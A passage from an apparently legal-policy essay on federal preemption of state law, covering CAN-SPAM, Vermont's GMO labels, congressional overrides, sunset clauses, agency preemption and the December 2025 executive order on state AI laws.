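The shoppers brought these suits under California's consumer protection laws, but the state's officials can also enforce the same rules. A state that copies a federal rule can decide how severely to punish violations, but Congress and the agency still decide what counts as a violation. If the FDA relaxed its rule on colouring, California would have to relax its version too, because a stricter one would no longer be identical to the federal rule.

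Congress can also let state attorneys general sue under the federal statute itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent* says that only the federal government can enforce the food and drug statute, apart from "a limited exception" for some state actions. That exception lets states sue over certain food labelling violations after notifying the FDA, but not if the agency is already pursuing the case.

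HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, gives patients no right to sue, and for years the Department of Health and Human Services handled civil enforcement alone. In 2009 Congress gave state attorneys general the power to seek court orders and damages for their residents. They must notify the department, which can join the case, and they cannot sue over a violation while a federal action about it is pending. Congress limited damages to $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for violations of the same rule.

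Preemption does not threaten this power, because the attorney general is enforcing federal law. The power also helps when an injury is small or hard to trace, since a state official does not have to find a victim willing to sue. But Congress sets the penalties and conditions, and can withdraw the power at any time. The power also adds nothing to what companies must do, so enforcing a weaker federal rule only partly makes up for a state's loss of its own stricter one.

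### When the federal duty is only to publish

Suppose Congress required every frontier AI developer to publish how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage. The law does not specify what the tests must involve, and it bars states from imposing any requirement about such risks "in addition to or different from" the federal one. A developer publishes a document saying that its staff spend two days checking whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. The staff do this and find nothing. Criminals then use the model to black out a city. A factory that lost $50 million in the blackout sues the developer, with strong evidence that a month of testing would have revealed the danger.

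The factory would most naturally claim that the developer tested its model carelessly. But the federal law doesn't require testing, so a state duty to test for longer would add to it, and a court that followed *Riegel* would probably reject the claim. The factory could bring a parallel claim instead, but it would recover nothing, however generous the state's remedies were, because the developer met its only federal duty, which was to publish a document.

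Even if the developer had published nothing, the factory would struggle to show that the missing document caused the blackout. A state attorney general with the power to seek penalties would not have to prove causation, so public enforcement works better than private lawsuits for a duty to publish. But the penalty would be for failing to publish, and the developer could avoid it in future by publishing the same two-day plan.

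If the law also required developers to follow their published documents, a state could allow damages for violations. The factory would then have a claim if the staff had skipped the two-day check and the check would have found the danger. A ban on false statements would similarly support a claim if the developer had described tests it never carried out. In both cases, though, the court would apply a standard that the developer had written. A rival that promised a month of testing and stopped after three weeks would have broken the law, despite testing for much longer than a developer that complied by completing the two days it had promised.

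If Congress had required a month of testing by outside experts, the careless developer would have broken a federal rule, and the factory could claim its $50 million under the state's ordinary negligence law. The preemption clause and the state's remedies would be the same as before.

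## Spam and genetically modified food: federal disclosure laws that replaced stricter state ones

If states can only add remedies to a federal standard, people depend on Congress to make that standard strict. The companies it will bind usually influence it, and sometimes they ask for it. Tobacco companies wanted a federal law in 1965, after the FTC and several states had begun to act. Email marketers and food manufacturers later backed federal laws that replaced stricter ones in California and Vermont.

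### Why companies ask Congress for a law

In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian observed that inconsistent state rules could push an industry to lobby for a uniform federal one. They argued that the first significant federal air pollution laws came about partly because carmakers and the soft coal industry, threatened with inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, sought federal standards that would preempt them. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) calls this idea defensive preemption theory and uses it to explain when Congress is likely to act.

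When no state regulates an industry, it usually does best with no law at all and opposes any federal bill. Once a large state passes a strict law and others seem likely to follow with different ones, the industry weighs the federal bill against the state laws it expects. Companies may be able to negotiate milder terms in Congress, and a national standard saves them from tracking many sets of rules. But they get these benefits only if the federal law prevents states from setting stricter rules.

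Suppose a state law would cost a company $10 million a year and a milder federal law would cost it $4 million. If the state law has a 25% chance of taking effect, its expected cost is $2.5 million, and the company should oppose the federal bill. If the chance rises to 75%, the expected cost is $7.5 million, and the company should support the bill. Industry support should therefore grow as a strict state law gets closer to taking effect.

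People who want more regulation also have reasons to go to Congress. They may fear that states will compete for industry by lowering their standards, or that pollution will drift in from a state with weak rules. DeShazo and Freeman thought neither reason applied to climate change. In their view, environmentalists went to Congress too because state climate laws still left them unsatisfied. DeShazo and Freeman call this convergence "hitting the regulatory sweet spot".

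The theory is better at explaining why both sides turn to Congress than at predicting what happens there, because both sides can want a federal law without agreeing on its contents. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass climate legislation soon and to include a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

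*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) explains the environmental laws of the late twentieth century differently. It argues that older industrial states, which were already moving towards regulation, gained a competitive advantage by imposing minimum air standards on less developed states. This would explain why Congress sets floors, whereas defensive preemption explains why it sets ceilings, so each theory may be right about different statutes. *Trumping State Regulators and Juries* (2017), an opinion article in The American Prospect, gives a recent example of defensive preemption. The chemical industry spent years pressing Congress to preempt strict state laws on toxic substances, and succeeded in 2016.

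### California's ban on unsolicited email

In September 2003 California enacted SB 186, which prohibited companies from emailing advertisements to Californians who had neither agreed to receive them nor done business with the sender. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. President Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on the same 1 January date, according to the notes to its section on state law, *Effect on other laws*. California's consent requirement never came into force.

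| | SB 186 | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| First advertisement to a stranger | Illegal without consent | Legal if it is honest, identifies itself as an advertisement and offers a way to opt out |
| Someone who wants no advertisements | Need do nothing | Must opt out with each sender |
| Lawsuits by recipients | Up to $1,000 per message | None |
| Other enforcement | State attorney general and email providers | FTC and other federal agencies, state attorneys general, and internet providers that spam has harmed |

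The timing broadly fits the theory. The Senate passed its version of the federal act without a dissenting vote a month after California's governor signed SB 186, and the Direct Marketing Association, the industry's main trade group, supported the act. But senators had introduced the bill that April, and many states had already passed spam laws. California's law probably made marketers' existing demand for a federal law more urgent.

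The preemption clause in the U.S. Code displaces any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, but it spares such a law insofar as the law prohibits "falsity or deception" in a message. It also preserves state laws that are not specific to email, such as contract and tort law, and state laws on fraud or computer crime. According to a Senate report, states could still ban deceptive subject lines but could not require advertisers to use particular labels or formats.

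Like the 1969 cigarette clause, this one displaces state rules by subject, so it displaced California's consent requirement even though the federal act does not require consent. A clause like the one for medical devices, which displaces state rules only where a federal requirement applies, would have given California at least an argument for keeping its law.

Congress had an unusually good reason to want a single rule for email. It found that state laws did not seem to be working, partly because an email address does not show where its owner lives, so an honest business could not easily tell which state's law applied. As with cigarette labels, though, the reason for having a single rule did not require a mild one. The European Union had decided in 2002 to require consent for most email marketing to individuals.

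The act did give people in states with no spam law a legal right to stop a company's messages. It also required senders everywhere to give a postal address and made some kinds of falsified email a federal crime.

### How courts read the exception for deception

The first appeals court to interpret the exception read it narrowly. Between December 2004 and February 2005, the travel site Cruise.com sent 11 advertisements to an address belonging to Mummagraphics, an Oklahoma internet company whose president, Mark Mumma, ran websites opposing spam. Each message contained an opt-out link, a postal address and a toll-free phone number. Mumma refused to use the link, saying "only idiots do that". He threatened to sue Cruise.com's parent company for at least $150,000 unless it paid him $6,250.

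The messages contained errors. They said that the recipient had signed up for the mailing list, which Mummagraphics denied, and their technical headers included a domain name that Mummagraphics said had no connection to Cruise.com. An Oklahoma statute prohibited emails that misrepresented their origin, apparently even if the mistake fooled nobody. Mummagraphics argued that the statute was a law against "falsity", so the exception protected it from preemption.

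In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics Inc* (2006), Judge Wilkinson disagreed. "False" can mean incorrect or deceitful, and he chose the second meaning because Congress had paired "falsity" with "deception", which is a tort. The exception therefore covered wrongful misrepresentations but not immaterial errors. The federal claims also failed, because the act prohibits only header information that is "materially" false or misleading.

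Congress wrote "materially" into the rule for senders but left it out of the exception for states. That could have helped Mummagraphics, because Congress may have meant to let states go further. Wilkinson's stronger argument was that a company unable to tell where its recipients live has to follow the strictest state law for all of them, so Oklahoma's rule would have become "a de facto national standard", tougher than the one Congress had chosen. This pressure to follow the strictest state law also leads companies to seek preemption.

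In the blog post *Fourth Circuit Rejects Anti-Spam Lawsuit*, Goldman (2006) called the ruling "huge" because he had found it hard to imagine an email marketer winning, given how much people, including judges, hate spam.

The Ninth Circuit adopted Wilkinson's reading three years later in *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* James Gordon had set up email accounts to attract advertisements and sued the companies that sent them. He had not held a job since at least 2004, and his only income came from settlements. His "clients" gave him batches of 10,000 to 50,000 messages and took a share of the proceeds.

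The court rejected Gordon's federal claims because Congress had let private parties sue only if they provided internet access and spam had harmed them in that role beyond the annoyance an ordinary recipient feels, for example by crashing their servers or forcing them to buy equipment. Washington State's law, by contrast, let any recipient claim $500 per message. Gordon argued that Virtumundo's messages broke that law by obscuring who had sent them. The court held that the federal act preempted this claim because unclear "from" lines did not amount to falsity or deception, as Hogan Lovells' *Ninth Circuit Rules on CAN-SPAM Standing Requirements* explains.

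Both cases involved people who collected spam to sue over it, which may have made the judges more receptive to a narrow reading. States have kept more power over messages that mislead. A court upheld a Maryland law against fraudulent or misleading commercial email, according to Hunton's *Federal Preemption of State Law*. In *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), a California appeals court allowed claims under California's ban on deceptive email and held that plaintiffs did not have to prove every element of fraud. Californians can still claim up to $1,000 for each deceptive message.

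In a 2025 case against the clothing chain Old Navy, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's ban on misleading subject lines covers false claims about how long a sale will last. A false deadline is much closer to ordinary deception than an unfamiliar domain name is. Inside Class Actions' *Recent Class Actions Under State Anti-Spam Laws Target Retail Email Marketing Practices* (2025) describes the wave of similar suits against retailers. The retailers argue that CAN-SPAM preempts the suits, but several federal district courts have refused to dismiss them on that ground, LexBlog reports.

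The federal act does not seem to have reduced spam. In *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis* (2009), the criminologist Alex Kigerl compared about two million spam messages sent between 1998 and 2008 and found no visible effect on volume. California's law might not have done much better against criminals who hide their identity or work from abroad, since they ignore both state and federal rules. California's law would have mattered more for established companies, which are easy to identify and have money to lose. The federal act lets those companies email anyone until the recipient tells them to stop.

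### Vermont's label for genetically engineered food

Vermont's Act 120, passed in 2014, required a disclosure on the package of most foods made with genetically engineered ingredients. It took effect on 1 July 2016, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough other states joined them.

The theory seems to require a large state, and Vermont has only about 0.2% of the country's population. But food companies ship the same packages to many states, so even a tiny state can put pressure on a national industry if companies cannot cheaply treat it separately and do not want to stop selling there. In March 2016 General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide because separate labels for Vermont would cost too much. Several other big manufacturers made similar announcements.

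The industry first sought preemption while offering almost nothing in return. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have barred state labelling laws and made federal disclosure voluntary, but a similar bill stalled in the Senate the following March. Congress then agreed on a compromise that gave the industry preemption and labelling supporters mandatory disclosure, much as DeShazo and Freeman's account would suggest. President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

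The ban on state labelling rules applied at once, and Vermont stopped enforcing its law. Congress gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the detailed federal disclosure rule. The department published it in December 2018, and compliance became mandatory on 1 January 2022. For almost five and a half years, manufacturers had no general legal duty anywhere in the United States to tell shoppers about genetically engineered ingredients. The act preserved state-law remedies, but until 2022 there was no federal duty that anyone could use them to enforce.

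The new duty was also easier to satisfy. Vermont had required words on the package. Under the federal act, a manufacturer could use words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Congress ordered a study of whether shoppers could use the codes, and told the department to add another option if they could not. The consulting firm Deloitte conducted the study and found in 2017 that most participants ran into technical problems. The department kept the codes and let companies offer the information by text message instead. A federal district judge held in 2022 that this did not meet Congress's instruction, because a shopper whose package had only the code still had no other way to get the information.

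Enforcement is weaker too. The department can inspect a company's records, hold a hearing and publish what it finds, but it cannot recall the product or fine the company for leaving out the disclosure.

The department also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar from engineered beets, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Vermont's law had no such exemption. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the department had made a legal error, because material that a test fails to detect may still be present. The government then had to reconsider which foods needed a disclosure, nine years after Congress displaced Vermont's law.

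The stricter label was not necessarily the better policy. The National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that engineered foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), by Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, compared surveys in Vermont and the rest of the country, and found that opposition to these foods fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere after the labels appeared. This result does not support manufacturers' fear that shoppers would take a plain label as a warning, though it may not hold everywhere, since the labels were in force only briefly and in one state.

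As with spam, the federal act protected people whom the state law did not. Shoppers in the other 49 states gained a right to disclosure, and the act covered some meat-containing products that Vermont had exempted. The gain was smaller because several large manufacturers had already decided to label nationwide because of Vermont's law. But those companies could have changed their minds, and smaller ones might never have followed.

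Congress could have achieved that wider coverage without the gap of almost five and a half years by keeping state labelling laws in force until the federal duty began. Manufacturers would then have had a reason to want the federal rule finished quickly. Under the act, they were already protected from state laws and gained nothing from an early deadline.

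## How often Congress undoes preemption

Congress seldom restores powers that states have lost to preemption, and when it does, it usually returns only part of what they lost. It could give Vermont back its power over food labels with a single sentence in a new statute. It could also undo almost any Supreme Court ruling in favour of preemption, because those rulings interpret existing statutes and do not limit what Congress may enact next.

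### Counting the reversals

An unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, *New Evidence on the Presumption Against Preemption* (2007), studied how Congress responds to the Supreme Court's preemption decisions. From 1983 to 2003 the Court decided just over six preemption cases a term and found state law preempted in about half of them, leaving roughly 65 rulings that states, or people suing under state law, might have asked Congress to reverse. Sharpe (2011), in *Legislating preemption*, wrote that Congress had historically "done little to second guess" such decisions, whether because it was apathetic, made a mistake or could not build a majority.

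*Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) counts how often Congress reversed Supreme Court decisions on federal statutes of every kind. It counts a new law as an override if the law overrules a decision outright, changes the rules enough that the same case would come out differently, or keeps the original result but changes the outcome of later cases. The 2009 tobacco act's exception for cigarette advertising is the third kind, since it protects only new state rules.

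They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions, a little over six a year. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell steeply after 1998. These totals include tax, bankruptcy, civil rights and many other subjects, so they indicate how often Congress overrides the Court in general, not how often it restores state power.

The count also depends on which sources researchers use. The law professor Richard Hasen relied on committee reports and concluded that overrides had fallen sharply after 1991. Christiansen and Eskridge also checked decisions that the legal database Westlaw marks as superseded by statute, and found many overrides that the reports had missed. Both sides attribute the later decline to polarization in Congress, according to SCOTUSblog, but Christiansen and Eskridge expected it to be temporary.

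Some of their other findings help explain why preemption rulings tend to survive. Congress was more likely to override a decision if the justices had split closely or had rejected a federal agency's view. The Court decided *Riegel*, the device case, and *Durnell*, the Roundup case, by wide margins, and the federal government supported the manufacturer in both. The Court often agrees with agencies in preemption cases. *Vetogates, Chevron, Preemption* (Eskridge, 2008) examined 131 such cases between 1984 and 2006 in which an agency's rule, order or interpretation was relevant, and found that the Court had followed the agency in 94 of them, though in some of those the agency opposed preemption.

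These are only correlations, but one suggests that *Riegel* was more likely to be overridden. Congress more often overrode decisions that followed a statute's plain words despite strong evidence that the legislature had intended something else, and Justice Ginsburg complained that the Court had done this in *Riegel*.

*Federal Preemption: The Numbers*, a summary of a study of the Rehnquist and Roberts Courts, reports that preemption cases are less likely than other cases to be unanimous or nearly so, and that the justices tend to divide along ideological lines. Close votes should make overrides more likely, but an issue that splits the justices by ideology will probably split Congress too, and a divided Congress leaves the ruling in place.

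### Why preemption lasts

A bill to restore state power has to get through the same process as any other bill. Eskridge counts at least nine "vetogates", or points where a bill can die. They include committees in both chambers, the House Rules Committee, the Senate filibuster, the negotiations over a common text and the president's veto. About 90% of bills die in committee. In the Senate, 41 members can block most bills that reach the floor.

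These obstacles help protect state law from preemption, but once a preemption clause has passed, they make it hard to repeal. Forty-one senators could have blocked the clause but cannot remove it, and a different 41 can keep it in place even if most of Congress now thinks it was a mistake.

Preemption also gives companies a reason to defend the federal law, even those that may have opposed federal regulation at first. A business that has designed one product, label or benefit plan for the whole country would have to pay to go back to several. Customers and workers may benefit from the uniform system too, so opposition to undoing preemption is not always self-serving.

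Preemption also keeps states from showing how their policies work in practice. If Vermont's label had stayed on packages for ten years, Congress could have looked at what it cost manufacturers and whether shoppers used it. Without that evidence, supporters of a state policy have to rely on predictions, while opponents can point to a federal system that already works to some extent. Evidence from other countries can help, but opponents can easily dismiss it as coming from a different market.

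States have some political influence in Congress. Christiansen and Eskridge list state and local governments among the groups whose interests many overrides have addressed. But a state that wants its power back needs other states to care about the same issue, and many of them may never have planned to use that power.

Even a successful bill may change less than its sponsors hoped. In *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides*, the law professor Deborah Widiss finds that lower courts often keep following a precedent after Congress has overridden it. She thinks they mostly fail to notice the new law, since the same courts adjust quickly when the Supreme Court overrules itself. Sharpe adds that Congress can threaten or withhold an agency's budget, but has few ways to correct judges once a law passes, other than legislative history and the threat of another override.

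### The device bill that never reached a vote

After *Riegel*, the Medical Device Safety Act had about as good a chance as such a bill is likely to get. Members of Congress introduced it in 2008, within months of the decision, and again in 2009. It would have added a short provision exempting damages suits under state law from the device preemption clause, including suits already in court. It would not have restored the states' power to regulate devices directly.

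In 2009 Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. The bill's sponsors included Henry Waxman and Edward Kennedy, who chaired the two committees responsible for it. Both committees heard testimony, but neither chamber voted on the bill. The device industry argued that lawsuits would slow innovation and that juries would second-guess the FDA. The same committees were also writing that year's health insurance reform, which left little time for a smaller dispute over liability.

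So a bill can fail even when its committee chairmen support it, because enough of Congress must also treat it as a priority. Congress had no deadline for dealing with *Riegel*, and the ruling would stay in force unless Congress acted.

### ERISA and the Hawaii exception

The preemption clause in ERISA, the 1974 law on employee benefits, has survived for more than half a century with only narrow exceptions. One exception concerns Hawaii. In June 1974, three months before ERISA became law, Hawaii required employers to provide health insurance for most employees who worked at least 20 hours a week. An oil company challenged the requirement, lower federal courts held that ERISA preempted it, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1981.

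Congress exempted Hawaii's law from ERISA preemption in January 1983, in a provision attached to a tax bill. The exemption covered the law only as it stood on 2 September 1974, the day ERISA became law, plus any later changes needed to administer it effectively. Congress also declared that the exemption should not set a precedent for any other state.

Hawaii's frozen law caps an employee's required contribution for basic coverage at half the premium or 1.5% of wages, whichever is less. Health premiums have since risen much faster than wages, so employers have had to pay a growing share. If Hawaii's legislature wanted to change that balance or require better coverage, it would have to return to Congress, because the exemption preserved only the existing policy.

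Hawaii also had an advantage over most states because it had passed its law before ERISA, so Congress could respond to an actual programme that a court had stopped. A state that thought of the same idea in 1975 had no existing programme for Congress to restore.

Congress came closest to a broader change in 2001, during a national debate over health plans that refused to pay for treatment. The House and the Senate each passed a patients' rights bill that would have made it easier to sue these plans, including in state courts. The two bills set different limits on lawsuits and damages, and President Bush threatened to veto the Senate's version. The chambers never agreed on a single bill, so neither version became law and the existing rule stayed in place.

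### Partial restorations for railways and banks

Congress succeeded more clearly in undoing preemption after a railway accident. In January 2002 a Canadian Pacific train derailed near Minot, North Dakota, and released a cloud of ammonia that killed one person and injured many others. Federal courts held that the railway safety statute preempted the victims' claims, even claims that the company had broken federal rules.

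In 2007 Congress amended the statute to allow state-law damages claims against a railway that had broken a federal safety standard or "its own plan, rule, or standard" created under a federal regulation or order. The amendment applied retroactively from the date of the Minot derailment. Juries still could not impose stricter standards than the federal ones, so Congress restored only parallel claims. This was a much smaller change than the device bill proposed. Supporters could also point to a single disaster, and they put the provision in a large security bill that was going to pass anyway.

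Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. Sharpe describes the act's banking provisions as an attempt to reverse a twenty-year expansion of preemption. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had issued rules overriding state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a bank's powers. Almost any rule conditions what a bank does, so this left states very little authority over national banks' lending.

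Under Dodd-Frank, a state consumer finance law does not apply to national banks if it discriminates against them, if another federal law preempts it, or if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a bank's exercise of its powers. The act also required the OCC to judge state laws case by case and told courts to give the OCC's conclusions less deference. It ended the preemption for banks' subsidiaries that the Supreme Court had approved in 2007. In 2011 the OCC dropped its "obstruct, impair, or condition" wording but kept its lists of the kinds of state law that do not apply to national banks.

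*Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) tested how much had changed. New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' advance payments for property taxes and insurance. Bank of America paid none, and borrowers sued. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank in 2022. It reasoned that New York was trying to control a federal banking power, and that it did not matter how much the law interfered with that power.

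The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Because Dodd-Frank requires significant interference for preemption, a court has to assess how much a state law interferes in practice and compare it with the laws in the Court's earlier banking cases. The justices left a lower court to decide whether New York's law passed that test, so the borrowers still had no final answer fourteen years after Congress had tried to narrow preemption.

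The drafting was part of the trouble. Congress took its test from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), a case the bank had won, and the word "significantly" leaves room for dispute about every state law. Sharpe had warned of this in 2011. In his view, the Supreme Court leans towards federal control when Congress is unclear, a tendency he calls the "Centralization Default". He advised Congress to write precise rules if it wants states to keep their power, because it can safely use broad standards only if it wants preemption. He predicted that Dodd-Frank would leave more preemption in place than Congress intended. The appeals court's 2022 decision fits that prediction, but the Supreme Court's does not, because the Court enforced the limit Congress had written. Congress could have avoided much of the litigation by listing kinds of state law that national banks must obey.

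### What happens when preemption has an expiry date

A sunset clause on preemption shifts the burden of getting a bill through Congress to companies that want to keep a uniform rule, and 41 senators may be able to block that bill. Four such clauses have had mixed results.

| What federal law displaced | Original expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on cigarette advertising | July 1969 | Let the clause expire, then passed a broader permanent one in 1970 |
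| State interest-rate caps on business and farm loans | April 1983 | Let the clause expire |
| Some state rules on credit reporting | January 2004 | Made the clause permanent in December 2003 |
| State taxes on internet access | October 2001 | Renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 |

The credit-reporting clause came from 1996 amendments to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It barred states from regulating several matters, including how companies share customers' data with affiliates and the duties of businesses that supply information to credit bureaus. Its expiry would not have revived every older state law, because from January 2004 a state could have escaped preemption only by passing a new law that expressly supplemented the federal act and gave consumers greater protection.

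Lenders and credit bureaus warned that different state rules would disrupt a national credit market. California's financial privacy act, passed in August 2003, made that prospect more immediate. Congress removed the expiry date in a law that President Bush signed on 4 December 2003, less than a month before the deadline. The House had passed its version by 392 to 30 and the Senate by 95 to 2.

In return, the same law gave consumers a right to free annual credit reports, which several states already required, and added protections against identity theft. The approaching deadline probably helped, because the industry needed a bill and its critics could demand concessions. After 2003 the critics no longer had that leverage.

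The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. Supporters presented the ban as a pause that would let a young industry grow while a commission studied how to tax it. The commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress renewed the ban in 2001, about five weeks after it expired. The ban expired again in November 2003, and Congress renewed it in December 2004.

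In theory, states were free to tax internet access during those 13 months. But Congress backdated the renewal to the day the ban had lapsed, so a state that planned a new tax during the gap would have taken a considerable risk. In 2016, when the industry was no longer young, Congress made the ban permanent in a bill mostly about customs and trade enforcement. A few states had been allowed to keep taxes that predated the ban, and the bill required them to end those taxes by June 2020.

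The clause on business and farm loans is the best counterexample. By 1980, market interest rates had risen above many states' legal caps, so lenders could not lend profitably at the capped rates, and Congress overrode the caps. The override for most home mortgages was indefinite, though states had three years to opt out. The override for larger business and farm loans lasted only three years, and Congress let it end in April 1983. By then the prime rate, which banks charge their most reliable business customers, had fallen from a peak of more than 20% to about half that, so lenders probably had much less reason to fight for an extension.

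Three of the four temporary clauses eventually gave way to permanent preemption. These four cases are not a random sample, and they probably overstate how often temporary preemption becomes permanent. Clauses that expire on time are easier to forget than those Congress extends, which stay in the statute book, where lawyers continue to argue about them. The fraction is therefore not a forecast for the draft federal AI bill whose preemption would last three years.

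In these cases, companies won permanent preemption when they still wanted the uniform rule at the deadline and Congress could combine it with something else members wanted. This suggests that developers would probably campaign hard to renew a three-year AI clause, unless by then they found state rules easy to comply with. The internet tax ban also appealed to voters, who generally like laws that stop new taxes, but AI preemption lacks that appeal. AI safety rules may have more public support than taxes do, and a serious accident could make renewal much harder.

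Three years of preemption may also set states back more in AI than preemption did in credit reporting. Credit reports worked much the same way in 2003 as in 1996, so a state could resume regulating them roughly where it had left off. AI models change much faster, so a state would resume with little experience of regulating the systems then in use.

An expiry date also helps states more if their existing laws survive until then. If a preemption clause only suspends enforcement, those laws can take effect again the day it expires, so companies have to prepare for them. If the clause voids the laws or, like the credit-reporting clause, requires new ones, each legislature has to start again, perhaps while Congress is debating a renewal that would displace any new state law.

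## Preemption by executive order and agency action

Congress has to pass a statute to create or remove a preemption clause. A federal agency can sometimes displace state law without a new statute, but only with power Congress has already given it. This limit became important for AI in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to act against state AI laws. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on those laws earlier that year.

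### Where an agency gets its power

A valid federal regulation can displace state law just as a statute can, as the airbag rule did in *Geier*. But the agency must have had the authority to act, and the leading case on this point is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986).

The dispute was about how quickly telephone companies could write off the cost of their equipment. If a company writes off a switchboard over ten years instead of twenty, more of the cost goes into each year's phone bills. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) thought faster write-offs would encourage competition and new technology, and it ordered states to use its methods when they set rates for local service. Many states preferred slower methods that kept local bills down.

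The Supreme Court ruled for the states by five votes to two. The Communications Act of 1934 denies the FCC jurisdiction over charges for service within a state, and the Court held that the agency could not override that limit just because it thought national policy required it. It wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power. Forty years later, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) quoted this passage in a comment on behalf of 20 states and the District of Columbia to argue that the FTC could not preempt state AI laws.

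### The FDA's claim about drug labels

In 2006 the FDA issued a regulation on the format of drug labels. In the preamble, which explains the regulation but is not law, the agency wrote that its approval of a label was both a floor and a ceiling and preempted conflicting state law. When the FDA proposed the regulation in 2000, it had told states that it would not preempt their laws. The agency gave them no chance to comment on the change.

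The Supreme Court considered the preamble in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), which allowed a suit against a brand-name drug maker. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid IV push. A jury found the warning inadequate.

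Wyeth argued that courts should defer to the FDA's view that federal law preempted such claims. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, gave the preamble no weight because the FDA had not consulted the states, its claim did not fit the evidence of what Congress wanted, and it had abandoned its long-standing position without a reasonable explanation. Stevens accepted that an agency can help a court understand how a state law affects a federal programme, but he thought the value of its opinion depended on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it was. In *Geier*, by contrast, a binding regulation and a detailed record had supported the government's explanation.

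The next administration can also easily disown a preamble. Two months after the decision, President Obama told agencies to stop claiming preemption in preambles unless they also put the claim in the regulation itself and had a sound legal basis for it.

### Net neutrality and the cost of giving up power

In 2015 the FCC adopted net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for faster delivery. To do so, it classified broadband as a "telecommunications service", over which it has broad powers. Under new leadership, the FCC voted in 2017 to reclassify broadband as an "information service", over which it has much less power, and to repeal the rules. It expected states to adopt their own versions, so it also prohibited them from imposing any rule that it had repealed.

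In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but voted two to one to strike down its ban on state rules. The FCC had given up the authority to regulate broadband in this way, and the majority reasoned that an agency that cannot regulate a subject cannot stop states from doing so. A company could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with federal law, but the FCC could not block all such laws in advance.

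California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. Broadband trade groups argued that it conflicted with the FCC's policy of light regulation. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law, because the FCC's decision not to regulate more strictly reflected a lack of authority and could not by itself displace state law.

These cases make it hard for an administration to spare AI companies from both federal and state rules. An agency with power over a subject can sometimes choose light regulation and prevent states from upsetting that choice, as car safety regulators did with airbags. But if the agency says it lacks that power, states can regulate the subject unless Congress has barred them from doing so.

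### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2013 the Supreme Court applied this rule even to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. It ended the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and they must respect any discretion Congress has clearly given it.

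The change makes it harder for agencies to claim authority over AI under statutes that Congress wrote to regulate telephones or advertising. It matters less when an agency gives its opinion that federal law preempts a state rule, because the Court had already refused to defer to such an opinion in *Wyeth*.

Broadband again shows how the limit can help states. The FCC restored its net neutrality rules in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025. Relying on *Loper Bright*, the judges concluded, without deferring to the FCC, that broadband is an information service. Under the reasoning in *Mozilla*, the decision also made it harder for the FCC to stop states from adopting their own net neutrality rules.

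### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. Its stated policy is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. The order directs officials to use their existing powers, "consistent with applicable law". It does not declare any state law void, and could not have done so on its own, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress to make rules that bind the states.

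| Part of the order | Legal basis it cites | Deadline | Known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | Constitutional limits on state laws, existing federal regulations or any other ground | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; the department joined one suit and filed in support of another |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | A statute on the department's role in telecommunications | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
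| Conditions on broadband grants | The 2021 broadband statute | 11 March 2026 | No sign of withheld money as of June |
| Conditions on other grants | None; agencies must work out whether they have the power | None | No sign of withheld money as of June |
| FCC disclosure standard for AI models | None | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Apparently not begun |
| FTC statement on "truthful outputs" | The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; apparently not final |

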